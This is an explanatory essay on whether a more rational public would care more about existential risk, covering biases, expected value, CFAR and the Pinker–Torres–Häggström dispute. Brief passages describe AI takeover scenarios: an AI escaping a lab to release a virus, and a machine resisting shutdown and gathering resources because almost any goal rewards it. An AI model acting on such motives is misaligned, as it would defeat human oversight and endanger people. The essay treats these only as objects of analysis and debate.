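# Whether greater rationality would make the public care more about existential risk

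## What the question means

Existential risk is the risk that humanity will go extinct, or will permanently and drastically lose its future prospects. The possible causes researchers discuss most often are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, runaway climate change and uncontrolled artificial intelligence. The secular idea that humanity could come to an end is fairly recent. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Enlightenment, when geology, demography and the study of probability gave thinkers some means of assessing it. A small academic field now studies existential risk, and people in and around that field have often wondered why almost nobody else gives the subject much attention. One common answer is that people judge unfamiliar dangers poorly, and are even worse at handling very large numbers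 and very small probabilities. On this view, a more rational public would worry more.

Whether greater rationality would make the public care more about existential risk depends on the evidence and on what the words mean. "Existential risk", "rationality" and "care" each have more than one sense, and anyone who switches between them can make the claim true or false at will.

### Existential, catastrophic and speculative risk

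The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A risk is existential if it could cause the premature extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth, or could drastically and permanently ruin that life's chances of developing in a desirable way. A nuclear war that left no survivors would be an example. The word "premature" matters because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway, so extinction is a catastrophe in this sense only if it happens early.

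The second half of Bostrom's definition includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the technological capacity it could have reached. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that a humanity living sustainably and fairly for the next billion years, without major technological progress, would then count as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction by nuclear war. They suspect that few people would accept this, and they argue that any definition built on lost value ties the field to one group's values. If part of the definition rests on a contested ideal of the future, someone who doesn't care about that part has not necessarily reasoned badly.

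A narrower usage avoids the difficulty. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) uses "existential risk" to mean only the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Coleman and colleagues likewise asked respondents only about extinction.

A catastrophic risk, by contrast, is a risk of global harm from which humanity could recover. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom distinguished "endurable" disasters, which leave room for recovery or at least for coping, from "terminal" ones. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people, was endurable in this sense. Bostrom observes that neither the pandemic nor the two world wars make more than a faint mark on a graph of world population over the last century.

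Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and their descendants might go on for as long as the Earth stays habitable, perhaps another billion years. So a person can be deeply afraid of nuclear war, and well informed about it, without attaching any special importance to the chance that it would kill everyone.

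A risk of any size is speculative if it has no past instance from which anyone could estimate its frequency. A takeover by machine intelligence is speculative because there is no record of such events, whereas asteroid impacts have happened many times and scientists can work out roughly how often large ones occur. Bostrom thinks that most of the existential risk of the coming century may lie in speculative scenarios, to which nobody can assign a precise probability by rigorous statistical methods. He adds that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. If you cannot tell whether a cave holds a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you to enter, even if it turns out to have been empty. This is a fair point, but it does not settle how much people should give up to avoid such risks.

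### What rationality settles and what it leaves open

Rationality here means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's aims. Psychologists and philosophers call the first part epistemic rationality and the second instrumental rationality. The entry *Rationality* in the Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences distinguishes them as the questions of what is true and what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about both reasoning and the dangers of AI, uses the same pair in the essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*. The psychologist Steven Pinker combines the two, defining rationality as "the ability to use knowledge to attain goals".

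None of these definitions specifies which goals a person should have. Suppose one person wants above all to improve the lives of people now living, and another gives equal weight to people born ten thousand years from now. They may agree on every fact about pandemics and nuclear weapons, and reason without error, but still disagree about how much to spend on preventing extinction. Bostrom acknowledges that how serious a risk is, and even whether something counts as a risk, depends on a standard of evaluation. His own case assumes that the value of a life does not depend on when the person lives or whether they already exist. Coleman and colleagues point out that other ethical theories treat extinction as bad only to the extent that it causes suffering.

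Reasoning can affect a person's aims by showing that two of them conflict, or that one has consequences the person hadn't noticed. But someone who has seen all the consequences and still cares more about people alive today than about future generations is not irrational for doing so.

### How researchers measure reasoning skill

No single test measures all this, so researchers use short tests of particular skills. One such skill is cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a quick intuitive answer before accepting it. In the best-known test question, from *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005), a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

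If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs five cents. Most people immediately think it costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00 and the two together cost 2*x* + 1.00. Setting that sum equal to 1.10 gives *x* = 0.05.

Frederick gave this item and two similar ones to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third got none right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fewer than half got all three right. People who gave the wrong answer, "10 cents", also tended not to notice that the problem was tricky. They guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who answered "5 cents" guessed 62%.

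Numeracy, the skill of using numbers and probabilities, has its own tests. One item gives the chance of catching a viral infection as 0.0005 and asks how many people out of 10,000 would be expected to catch it. The answer is 0.0005 × 10,000, or 5. Lipkus and colleagues put the question to 463 adults aged 40 and over for *General performance on a numeracy scale among highly educated samples* (2001). *A new adaptive testing algorithm for shortening health literacy assessments* (Kandula, Ancker and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the results, in which only 48.6% answered correctly. In a later sample of patients at New York clinics, 32% did. Estimates of extinction risk often involve decimals this small, so a survey respondent who writes "1%" may not distinguish it from 0.01%.

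The two skills are hard to separate. To solve the bat-and-ball problem, a person must first reject ten cents and then do the algebra, and someone who answers "15 cents" has done the first step but got the second wrong. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, scored the steps separately and tested how well each predicted sound decisions, including whether people gave consistent estimates of risk. It is inconsistent, for instance, to think a visit to the dentist for a filling is more likely than a visit for any reason. Numerical ability predicted sound decisions, and the habit of checking one's intuitions added nothing to the prediction.

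Frederick and a co-author have since run 59 further studies of the problem and maintain that it measures more than arithmetic. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, finds their case interesting but indirect. In research by Byrd and a colleague, mathematical reflection tests correlated with moral decisions in the same way as an ordinary mathematics test did, but logical reflection tests did not. If people who do well on the bat and ball problem worried more about extinction than others, or less, it might be because they are good with numbers.

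Frederick's results suggest that such tests only weakly measure how much people value the future. High scorers were more patient about money over short periods: 60% of them preferred $3,800 next month to $3,400 this month, against 35% of low scorers. A moment's thought shows that waiting is the better deal, since the implied interest rate is 280% a year. But scores were unrelated to answers to two questions meant to isolate the bare preference for sooner over later, about when to have a massage and when to have a tooth pulled. Some evidence points the other way, since low scorers would pay about twice as much to get a book overnight. Oddly, high scorers also described themselves as thinking less about their own future. These choices are very different from decisions about later generations, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if reflection helps people see what a choice involves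 and does much less to determine what they want from it.

### Expected value

Most arguments for giving existential risk a high priority use expected value at some point. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. According to expected value theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected value.

Suppose a government can remove only one of two dangers. The first will certainly kill 5,000 people. The second has a 1% chance of killing 1,000,000 and a 99% chance of killing nobody. The expected number of deaths from the second is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so under the theory, the government should remove the second danger and let the 5,000 die. There is a 99% chance that this choice will save no one.

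Many people resist this reasoning. Some mistakenly round 1% down to zero. Others understand the calculation but reject the rule, which is a respectable position. Coleman and colleagues use expected value as their benchmark but acknowledge alternatives, such as theories that permit risk aversion, or a precautionary principle that ranks avoiding catastrophe above any amount of ordinary gain. Cremer and Kemp think relying on expected value is hard to justify under deep uncertainty and departs from best practice in disaster planning and climate science.

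The result is also only as reliable as the numbers that go in. In the example, the advice changes at a probability of 0.5%. If the government's advisers had put the unlikely danger at 0.4%, the expected deaths would have been 4,000 and the advice would have reversed, but nobody can be sure of telling 0.4% from 1% for a speculative risk. Estimates of the value at stake can differ far more, and better arithmetic won't reconcile them. Someone who counts only people now alive would put the loss from extinction at about eight billion lives. Bostrom, who also counts the people who would otherwise come to exist, puts it at 10<sup>16</sup> (ten thousand trillion) or more, even if humanity never leaves the Earth.

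### What it would mean to care more

Caring more about existential risk can mean thinking a catastrophe more likely, thinking it would be worse, giving it higher priority against other problems, or doing more about it. Coleman and colleagues asked separately about likelihood, badness and priority. They also asked how probable extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's very highest priority (the required likelihood). They did not measure behaviour.

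Different measures of concern about extinction are only loosely connected. Ruth, a hypothetical nurse, puts the chance of human extinction this century at 1%. She rates extinction 7 out of 7 for badness, but thinks the chance would have to reach 20% before preventing it deserved priority over hospitals and schools. After reading a long article about engineered viruses, she raises her estimate to 5%. Measured by that estimate, her concern has grown fivefold. But 5% is still well below 20%, so her priorities stay the same, and she does nothing new.

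The following year Ruth takes a statistics course, decides that her 5% mostly reflected the article she had read, and cuts it to 2%. She also reads Parfit, lent to her by a friend, and comes to believe that the loss of all later generations matters enormously. Her badness rating stays the same because it was already at the top of the scale, but her required likelihood drops to 1%. Extinction is now her top priority, although she thinks it less than half as likely as she did a year ago. She still votes as she always has, because no candidate on her ballot mentions extinction. A pollster would conclude that education had made her less worried after asking only about likelihood, but more worried after asking only about priorities. Even if Ruth and millions like her did start to act, governments and companies might not follow.

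### Four views of what better reasoning would do

The view that motivates the question is that people neglect existential risk because they reason badly about it, so better reasoning would make them more concerned. The most directly opposed view is that clear thinking would calm such fears, many of which owe more to vivid stories than to good evidence. Others expect better reasoning to divide the public further, because people use their reasoning skill largely to defend what their own group already believes. Still others think the real obstacle is institutions, whose incentives would keep them from acting on the risk however well the public reasoned about it.

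## The view that better reasoning leads to more concern

Yudkowsky, the best-known holder of this view, came to it partly out of frustration. He had spent years seeking support for a small institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and had repeatedly struggled to make progress. In 2009 he helped start LessWrong, a website about reasoning. In an essay there, *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he wrote that some causes would gain if people reasoned better, because appreciating them takes "a little more rationality than usual". He counted atheism and marijuana legalisation among these causes, and considered his own institute an extreme example. So he turned to the more general job of "creating rationalists".

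He did not expect all of them to join him. Some would work on other things, and he said that was fine. He claimed only that a population with more good reasoners would contain more people able to see the point of work like his.

Another essay of his, *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, is about religion, but it suggests how one might test the idea. Students would take a course in general reasoning that never mentions or hints at religion. Five years later, a survey would compare how many of them and how many of a control group had lost their faith. If a larger share of the students had, the general skills must be responsible, because nobody argued for the conclusion. Yudkowsky thought the skills were basic enough to teach in one undergraduate course with no prerequisites, although some Nobel laureates seemed to him to lack them.

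The same design would work for concern about extinction. Researchers could teach people about probability and bias using examples from medicine and house-buying, then see whether they later worry more about engineered pandemics than people who didn't take the course. A teacher who used pandemics as the standard example of a neglected risk would spoil the test, since the students might simply have absorbed the teacher's opinion.

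### Which way the biases push

The psychological case predates these essays. Yudkowsky's chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, reviewed about ten findings, most of them from research on "heuristics and biases". A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a decent answer quickly, and a bias is the systematic error that results when it doesn't. Some of the biases in the chapter increase concern, while others reduce it.

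The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because "rope" is easier to think of than "park". They make similar mistakes about causes of death. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely tracked how much newspapers reported each kind of death.

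Nobody remembers a human extinction, so the availability heuristic (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) should make people underestimate the risk. Yudkowsky compares them to residents of flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they have seen as the worst that could happen. Dams and levees can increase the average yearly damage, because they stop the small floods that would have kept people wary, and people then take fewer precautions.

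On the other hand, some ways for the world to end are easy to picture. Yudkowsky complains about journalists who cite the *Terminator* films as if a machine uprising had already happened. Availability bias probably lowers concern about extinction in general but raises it for the scenarios that film-makers like. Pinker uses the same bias to argue that people are too afraid of catastrophe.

Vivid detail also leads people into the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Of 88 undergraduates, 89% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional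 forecasters made the same mistake in the early 1980s. Some estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would then break down. They gave higher estimates than forecasters who were asked about a break in relations for any reason.

The conjunction fallacy can inflate concern. A story in which an AI escapes from a laboratory, hires a biologist and releases a virus may sound more convincing than the statement that AI could kill everyone, but it must be less probable. Detailed reassurance can mislead in the same way when it depends on five safeguards all working.

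People also make the opposite mistake with lists of alternatives, where they tend to underestimate the chance that at least one will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 52%. Extinction could come from any of several causes, including ones nobody has thought of, so this error lowers concern about extinction as a whole. In an experiment on terrorism insurance, business students going to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 to cover both flights and $7.44 to cover the entire trip. A public that thinks this way will pay to stop one frightening plot and neglect defences that would help against almost any threat.

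How people feel about a technology affects how dangerous they think it is. When researchers told people about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, those people also changed their opinion of its risks, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. It lowers concern about technologies people like and raises it about those they dislike. Yudkowsky says he once expected greater benefits from AI than from anything else, and so felt no anxiety about it until he worked through the problems in more detail.

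Scope neglect is the failure of concern to grow in proportion to the number of people or things affected. In the best-known study, Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how large a tax increase they would accept to pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died this way each year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman and others think people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that their offers mostly reflect how the picture makes them feel.

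People's concern for human lives also grows much more slowly than the number of lives at risk. When researchers multiplied the stated number of deaths from chlorinated drinking water by 600, the amount people would pay to prevent them rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If feelings follow this pattern, a disaster that kills everyone will seem only a little worse than one that kills a few million.

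Scope neglect therefore reduces concern about the largest disasters only relative to concern about smaller ones. It doesn't affect how likely people think a disaster is. The bird study also doesn't show that anyone cares too little about 200,000 birds, because people could become consistent either by raising their offer for 200,000 birds to $8,000 or by cutting their offer for 2,000 birds to 88 cents.

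The effect of overconfidence on concern is less clear. Researchers asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions, such as how many eggs the United States produces. About 2% of the answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 42.6% did. Experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of including the true height, but none of the ranges did.

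Yudkowsky concludes that when an expert calls a disaster a million-to-one chance, without accident statistics or a well-tested model, the odds are probably more like 20 to 1. There is a good argument behind this, though the exact figure is hard to defend. Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong, and the true risk in that case is one in a thousand, the possible mistake alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million. The overall risk is then about eleven times what the physicist said. Such mistakes happen. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and a bomb expected to yield four to eight megatons yielded 15.

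But the argument applies to any danger that experts dismiss, however silly. Fifty independent dangers, each with odds of 20 to 1 against it, would give the world a more than 90% chance of ending. Overconfidence also affects people who are sure that something dramatic is coming. Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, and he later called this "complete gibberish" because he had no basis for such a precise forecast. Correcting overconfidence should make complacent people more worried and people who are certain of doom less worried. It raises overall concern only if the first group is larger, which it probably is.

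Bystander apathy affects whether people act. In a well-known experiment, smoke came into a room from under a door. Subjects who were alone reported it 75% of the time. In groups of three subjects, someone reported it only 38% of the time, and a subject sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. People in groups feel less responsible, and they look at one another to find out whether anything is wrong. If they all try to look calm while doing this, they see only calm faces. Yudkowsky suspects that people who ask why nobody is doing anything about existential risk are likewise judging the danger by how others react.

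Taking cues from other people's calm clearly lowers concern, but it isn't obviously a failure of reasoning. Such calm is usually decent evidence that there is no fire. It was misleading in the smoke experiment because the calm people were hired actors. Someone with no time to study virology may be sensible to take a cue from people who have.

The chapter's last item is Yudkowsky's own observation that extinction seems to put people into a different mode of thinking. People who would never hurt a child will hear about a threat to everyone and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. A proposal to destroy Paris would horrify them, yet they calmly discuss the end of the human species, which would include Paris and their own families. His explanation is that people respond to descriptions of events more than to the events themselves, and that the phrase "end of the world" belongs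 to myths and films. If he is right, this makes extinction seem less bad to people, even when they accept that it could happen. He called the observation anecdotal because in 2008 there were no experiments on the psychology of existential risk, and the experiments in his chapter are about other subjects, such as birds, embankments and the Linda problem.

### The argument from stakes

Someone free of all these biases would still need a reason to put extinction ahead of more likely harms. The usual reason is how much could be lost. With Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a project that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100 million, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, has an expected value of 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million lives. By this calculation, it is worth a hundred times as much as a project that is certain to save a million people.

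Scope neglect would explain why most people feel little about this. Nobody's feelings about 10<sup>16</sup> lives are 10<sup>16</sup> times as strong as their feelings about one, and Yudkowsky includes himself: "I cannot feel our future. All I can do is try to defend it." He thinks people have to do the multiplication on paper and act on the answer even though it doesn't move them.

But the result depends heavily on how many lives are counted. Someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive gets 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or 80 lives, from the same project, and a good hospital could save more. Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, said in the interview *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)* that preventing extinction might be equivalent to preventing seven billion early deaths, or "a trillion, trillion, trillion,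 trillion, trillion" of them, depending on how many people the future holds. Whichever number you choose, he said, "it ends up taking over the whole model". This was one of the uncertainties that led his organisation not to put all its money into one cause.

The second number is no easier to estimate. Nobody can measure a change of one in 100 million in the risk of extinction, or even be sure of its direction. Suppose there is a 51% chance that the project lowers the risk by that much and a 49% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected gain is then two million lives, but it becomes an expected loss of two million if the chances are reversed. No one can judge a new project's prospects to within two percentage points.

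People who want to give existential risk priority don't have to rely on such tiny probabilities. A programme that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a thousand would save eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today, which would be an excellent use of public money on almost any ethical theory. The argument is strongest when the risk is fairly large and can be reduced, and then it hardly depends on the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives.

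### The Center for Applied Rationality

Some people who shared Yudkowsky's view tried to act on it. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley, California, in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Salamon had been working on the risks of AI since 2008, when, by her estimate, the field amounted to about five full-time jobs.

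CFAR mainly ran residential workshops of four and a half days, where guests learned techniques for thinking and planning and tried them on their own problems. By 2020 it had run about sixty retreats of four days or more, according to a 2025 CFAR announcement. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (December 2025), Salamon says about 1,900 guests attended its longer programmes. She also says that most donations in those years came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they believed it would help in some other way.

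Salamon has said that around the time of Yudkowsky's essays, she and others imagined teaching rationality to hundreds of thousands of people through clubs and schools. By CFAR's first workshops in 2012, they had mostly settled on people willing to pay and practise, and above all on fairly small groups who might do a great deal of good, for example by working on AI safety. Many supporters thought CFAR was trying to make the general public more rational. Salamon says it wasn't, or not for long, but concedes that its public statements did too little to correct people who hoped it was.

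The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, recommended a grant of $111,757 for CFAR to train 45 promising AI students at a workshop planned for 2016. According to the project summary, which Kumar published in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (2016), even people with very high IQs have biases that are especially likely to affect their judgement about AI. This applies Yudkowsky's hypothesis about the public to AI researchers.

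In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on AI safety. It wanted to improve thinking among "the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk", and it named AI researchers, people with a serious interest in rationality, and students in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. It thought poor collective thinking hampered the work more than a shortage of supporters did. One heading in the announcement was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", a reference to the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability estimates. CFAR hoped to make people more accurate and let them reach their own conclusions.

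An organisation with such a strong opinion about the right conclusion might not have been able to do this. One reader replied that there would now be more pressure on people to accept that AI safety was important, and less encouragement to think it through for themselves. In a comment on Zolayvar's *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (2016), Salamon suggested describing the aim as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and asked for help in saying it more clearly.

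By 2025 Salamon had come to agree with some of the criticism. She writes that she was frightened about AI all the time during those years, and that she judged guests largely by whether they might do good work on AI safety, give money or spread the group's ideas. She also thinks the staff presented themselves as having more authority than they had earned. CFAR stopped running workshops for about five years, started again in November 2025 and no longer aims to recruit people to AI safety. It continued into 2026 despite missing its fundraising goal.

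Some of CFAR's guests went on to work on existential risk, and Salamon counts the organisation among the main creators of the AI safety movement. Why they did so is much harder to establish. They may have learned to reason better and been persuaded by the arguments. But they had also spent several days in a house with clever, likeable people who believed that AI might kill everyone, and many had come because they were already interested. The course that Yudkowsky imagined would have separated these explanations, because participants would not have been told the conclusion and there would have been a control group.

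### What the view has to assume

The view that a more rational public would care more about existential risk requires four things to be true. It cannot be more probable than the least probable of the four, by the same conjunction rule that the students broke in Linda's case.

1. The biases lower concern on balance. Bystander apathy and the lack of any remembered extinction do lower it, but vivid stories raise it, and overconfidence and the affect heuristic can work in either direction. Yudkowsky's chapter doesn't attempt to add them up.

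2. Training can remove the biases. The chapter is surprisingly gloomy about this. When researchers told mock jurors to avoid hindsight bias, the share who blamed a city for failing to foresee a flood was 56%, against 57% without the instruction. Practice and feedback on the 98% ranges did better, cutting the share of answers that fell outside from 34% to 19%, but it should have been 2%. Yudkowsky also warns that people who learn about biases may use the knowledge only against arguments they dislike.

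3. The risk still looks high once the biases are gone. Psychology can't establish this. As Yudkowsky says, anyone who wants to know the chance of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the historical record. For a speculative risk there is no such record, and a careful person might arrive at a high number, a low one or none at all.

4. People's values then make the risk a priority, and they act accordingly. Yudkowsky had doubts about this himself. He wrote in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* that people are nothing like maximisers of expected value, and that telling them a cause is the best thing they can do motivates them little more than telling them it is a cool thing to do.

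## The view that better reasoning leads to less concern

Steven Pinker accepts much of the psychology in Yudkowsky's chapter but draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. In a newspaper essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that people who understood their own biases would worry less about the end of the world, or at least about the more exotic ways it might come. He is making a factual claim, that the danger is smaller than it feels. Others grant that the danger may be considerable but still decline to put extinction first, because of their values or because they distrust the calculation, so discoveries about viruses or computers would not change their minds.

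### Why Pinker thinks people overestimate doom

Pinker's argument starts from the availability heuristic. If a robot uprising is as easy to picture as a nuclear war, he says, people may worry about both equally, and the more disasters they can picture, the likelier disaster in general seems. The news makes this worse. In *Enlightenment Wars*, an essay he wrote a year after the book, Pinker points out that journalists report life expectancy when it falls and ignore it in all the years when it rises. Commentators also have a motive to predict catastrophe, since it makes them seem serious rather than naive.

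Pinker also appeals to a long record of false alarms. His main example is the Y2K bug. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, and in the 1990s computer scientists warned that machines would take the year 2000 for 1900. The predicted results included plane crashes and missile launches. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker, a former programmer who doubted the warnings, was in New Zealand at midnight and phoned his family to say that nothing had happened. The people who made the repairs took the credit. Pinker's strongest evidence against them is that many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and, he says, had no problems either, which makes them a rough control group.

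Pinker thinks false alarms can themselves be disastrous. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of an Iraqi bomb was used to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Cremer and Kemp, who take existential risk far more seriously than Pinker does, share some of this worry. They think the field of existential risk studies currently poses a high "response risk", meaning a risk of harm from the response to a threat.

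Pinker thinks better reasoning would move public concern from speculative risks to well-documented ones. He calls climate change and nuclear war real and nowhere near solved, and he fears that mixing them with science fiction will make people treat them with less urgency than they deserve.

Steven Pinker groups the fear of artificial intelligence with the Y2K scare. He argues that intelligence and the urge to dominate go together in humans because evolution produced both, but that engineers can build intelligence without the urge to dominate. He also rejects the scenario in which a machine wrecks the world by accident while pursuing some innocent goal. Such a machine, he argues, would have to be clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what its makers meant, and its makers would have to be geniuses who gave it control of everything without testing it.

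In *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (2021), Olle Häggström, a Swedish probability theorist who writes about AI, gives a reason to doubt that ability and good sense must arrive together. He describes a program that is better than any human at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, but apparently lacks an insight every beginner picks up, that a box in a corner is stuck there for good. He also thinks Pinker has missed the usual argument about motives. That argument holds that a machine needs no urge to dominate, because almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. A machine might also understand its makers perfectly but pursue something else if training gave it the wrong goal.

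Pinker's confidence in 2019 rested partly on the limits of neural networks. He wrote that a translation network couldn't paraphrase a sentence or answer questions about it, and that many experts believed such networks had hit a wall. Neural networks now routinely paraphrase sentences and answer questions about them. This doesn't show that they will kill anyone, but it removes one reason to think the question remote.

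By March 2023, Pinker was objecting to the whole style of argument. In remarks that appear in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complains that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and extend a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". The arithmetic partly supports this objection. Ten independent steps that each look 80% likely give a conclusion that is only 11% likely (0.8<sup>10</sup>), which is a good answer to anyone who is certain of doom. But an 11% chance of extinction would be an emergency, and other chains of reasoning may lead to the same conclusion. For the risk to be negligible, the steps would have to be much less likely than that, or more numerous.

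### Whether talk of doom makes people give up

Pinker worries most about fatalism. If people think humanity is finished anyway, they may see no reason to give up fossil fuels or argue with governments about nuclear weapons. As evidence, he reports that in a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim and so we must look after ourselves and our loved ones.

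Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They asked how likely it was that "our existing way of life will end" in the next 100 years, and that "humans will be wiped out". Some 54% gave the end of our way of life a chance of 50% or more, and 24% said the same of extinction. The lowest point on the answer scale covered everything from no chance to 1 in 100, and the next was 1 in 10, so a person who believed the risk was one in a thousand had to give the same answer as a person who believed there was none.

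Respondents then said which statements about the future they agreed with, choosing as many as they liked from a series. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each of four statements, broken down by how likely they thought each disaster was.

| Statement (shortened) | End of our way of life: below 50% | End of our way of life: 50% or more | Extinction: below 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
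|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so look after ourselves and those we love | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| We must transform our worldview and way of life | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| Hope rests with a growing global movement | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |

Pinker's sentence is accurate, but it leaves a lot out. The majority was 52%, compared with 42% of less worried people. In the same worried group, 79% said we must transform our way of life to create a better future. The two figures add up to 131%, so at least 31% of the group agreed with both statements, and these people can hardly have given up. The statement closest to "eat, drink and be merry" was about enjoying life now. Only a third of the worried group agreed with it, a slightly smaller share than in the less worried group. *The End of Doom*, an article about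 the survey in *Reason*, reported the majority for looking after our own alongside the majority for transforming society.

Pinker could have put more emphasis on the respondents who expected extinction. They were 16 points more likely than others to agree with the "grim" statement, and no more likely to want to transform society. But half of that statement says the future looks grim, which anyone who expects humanity to die out will naturally accept. Nobody measured what these respondents did, and the survey can't show that warnings caused their pessimism. They also reported somewhat more stress in their own lives, so general unhappiness may explain some of their answers.

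People's beliefs about the cause of a disaster may matter more than how likely they think it is. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a University of British Columbia account of a newer study, reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global threats. This is the opposite of fatalism, though the finding concerns what people say they support.

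### The quarrel over Pinker's sources

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, went through part of Pinker's chapter almost line by line in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (2018), and continued the criticism in a Salon article, *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (2019). Several of the complaints are about quotations. Pinker had quoted the writer Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Torres wrote to Zencey, who replied that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context", and that he did believe humanity faced an ecological apocalypse.

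The complaint about Y2K has more substance. Pinker's source was a short *New York Times* article and video, and according to Torres both were more balanced than Pinker's account. The article said that much of the alarm was overblown but there had been legitimate concerns. The video cited a US Senate report which found that government and industry had averted a crisis, although they may have overspent by 30%. If so, Y2K was partly a real problem that people fixed. Pinker's point about unprepared countries still counts against the more extreme predictions.

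Torres quoted the sentence about the 2013 survey and replied that fear can also spur people to act, as it had in Torres's own case. Torres did not examine the survey's figures, which would have made a better reply than the anecdote.

Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, took Torres's side. He is a friend and co-author of Torres, and had once admired Pinker's work. He thinks a wish to paint a rosy picture of the world has spoiled Pinker's judgement on this subject. After a debate with Pinker in Brussels in 2017, he had also answered the argument that one more danger would overwhelm the public. He argued that if the danger from AI is imaginary, that argument is unnecessary, because nobody should spend time on imaginary dangers anyway. If the danger is real, accepting the argument means keeping quiet about something that could kill everyone. And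 if nobody knows whether it is real, a defender of the Enlightenment ought to want an open discussion.

Pinker replied in a letter, which the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He said the quotations were "apt sayings, not empirical summaries", and that he had never claimed the people he quoted agreed with him. He called the threat from AI "completely hypothetical" and said most AI researchers dismissed it. He wrote that nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, and that even his food processor had a safety guard. He also suggested that Torres was defending a career. He admitted only one mistake, the American spelling of "Centre" in the name of a British institute, and did not mention the survey.

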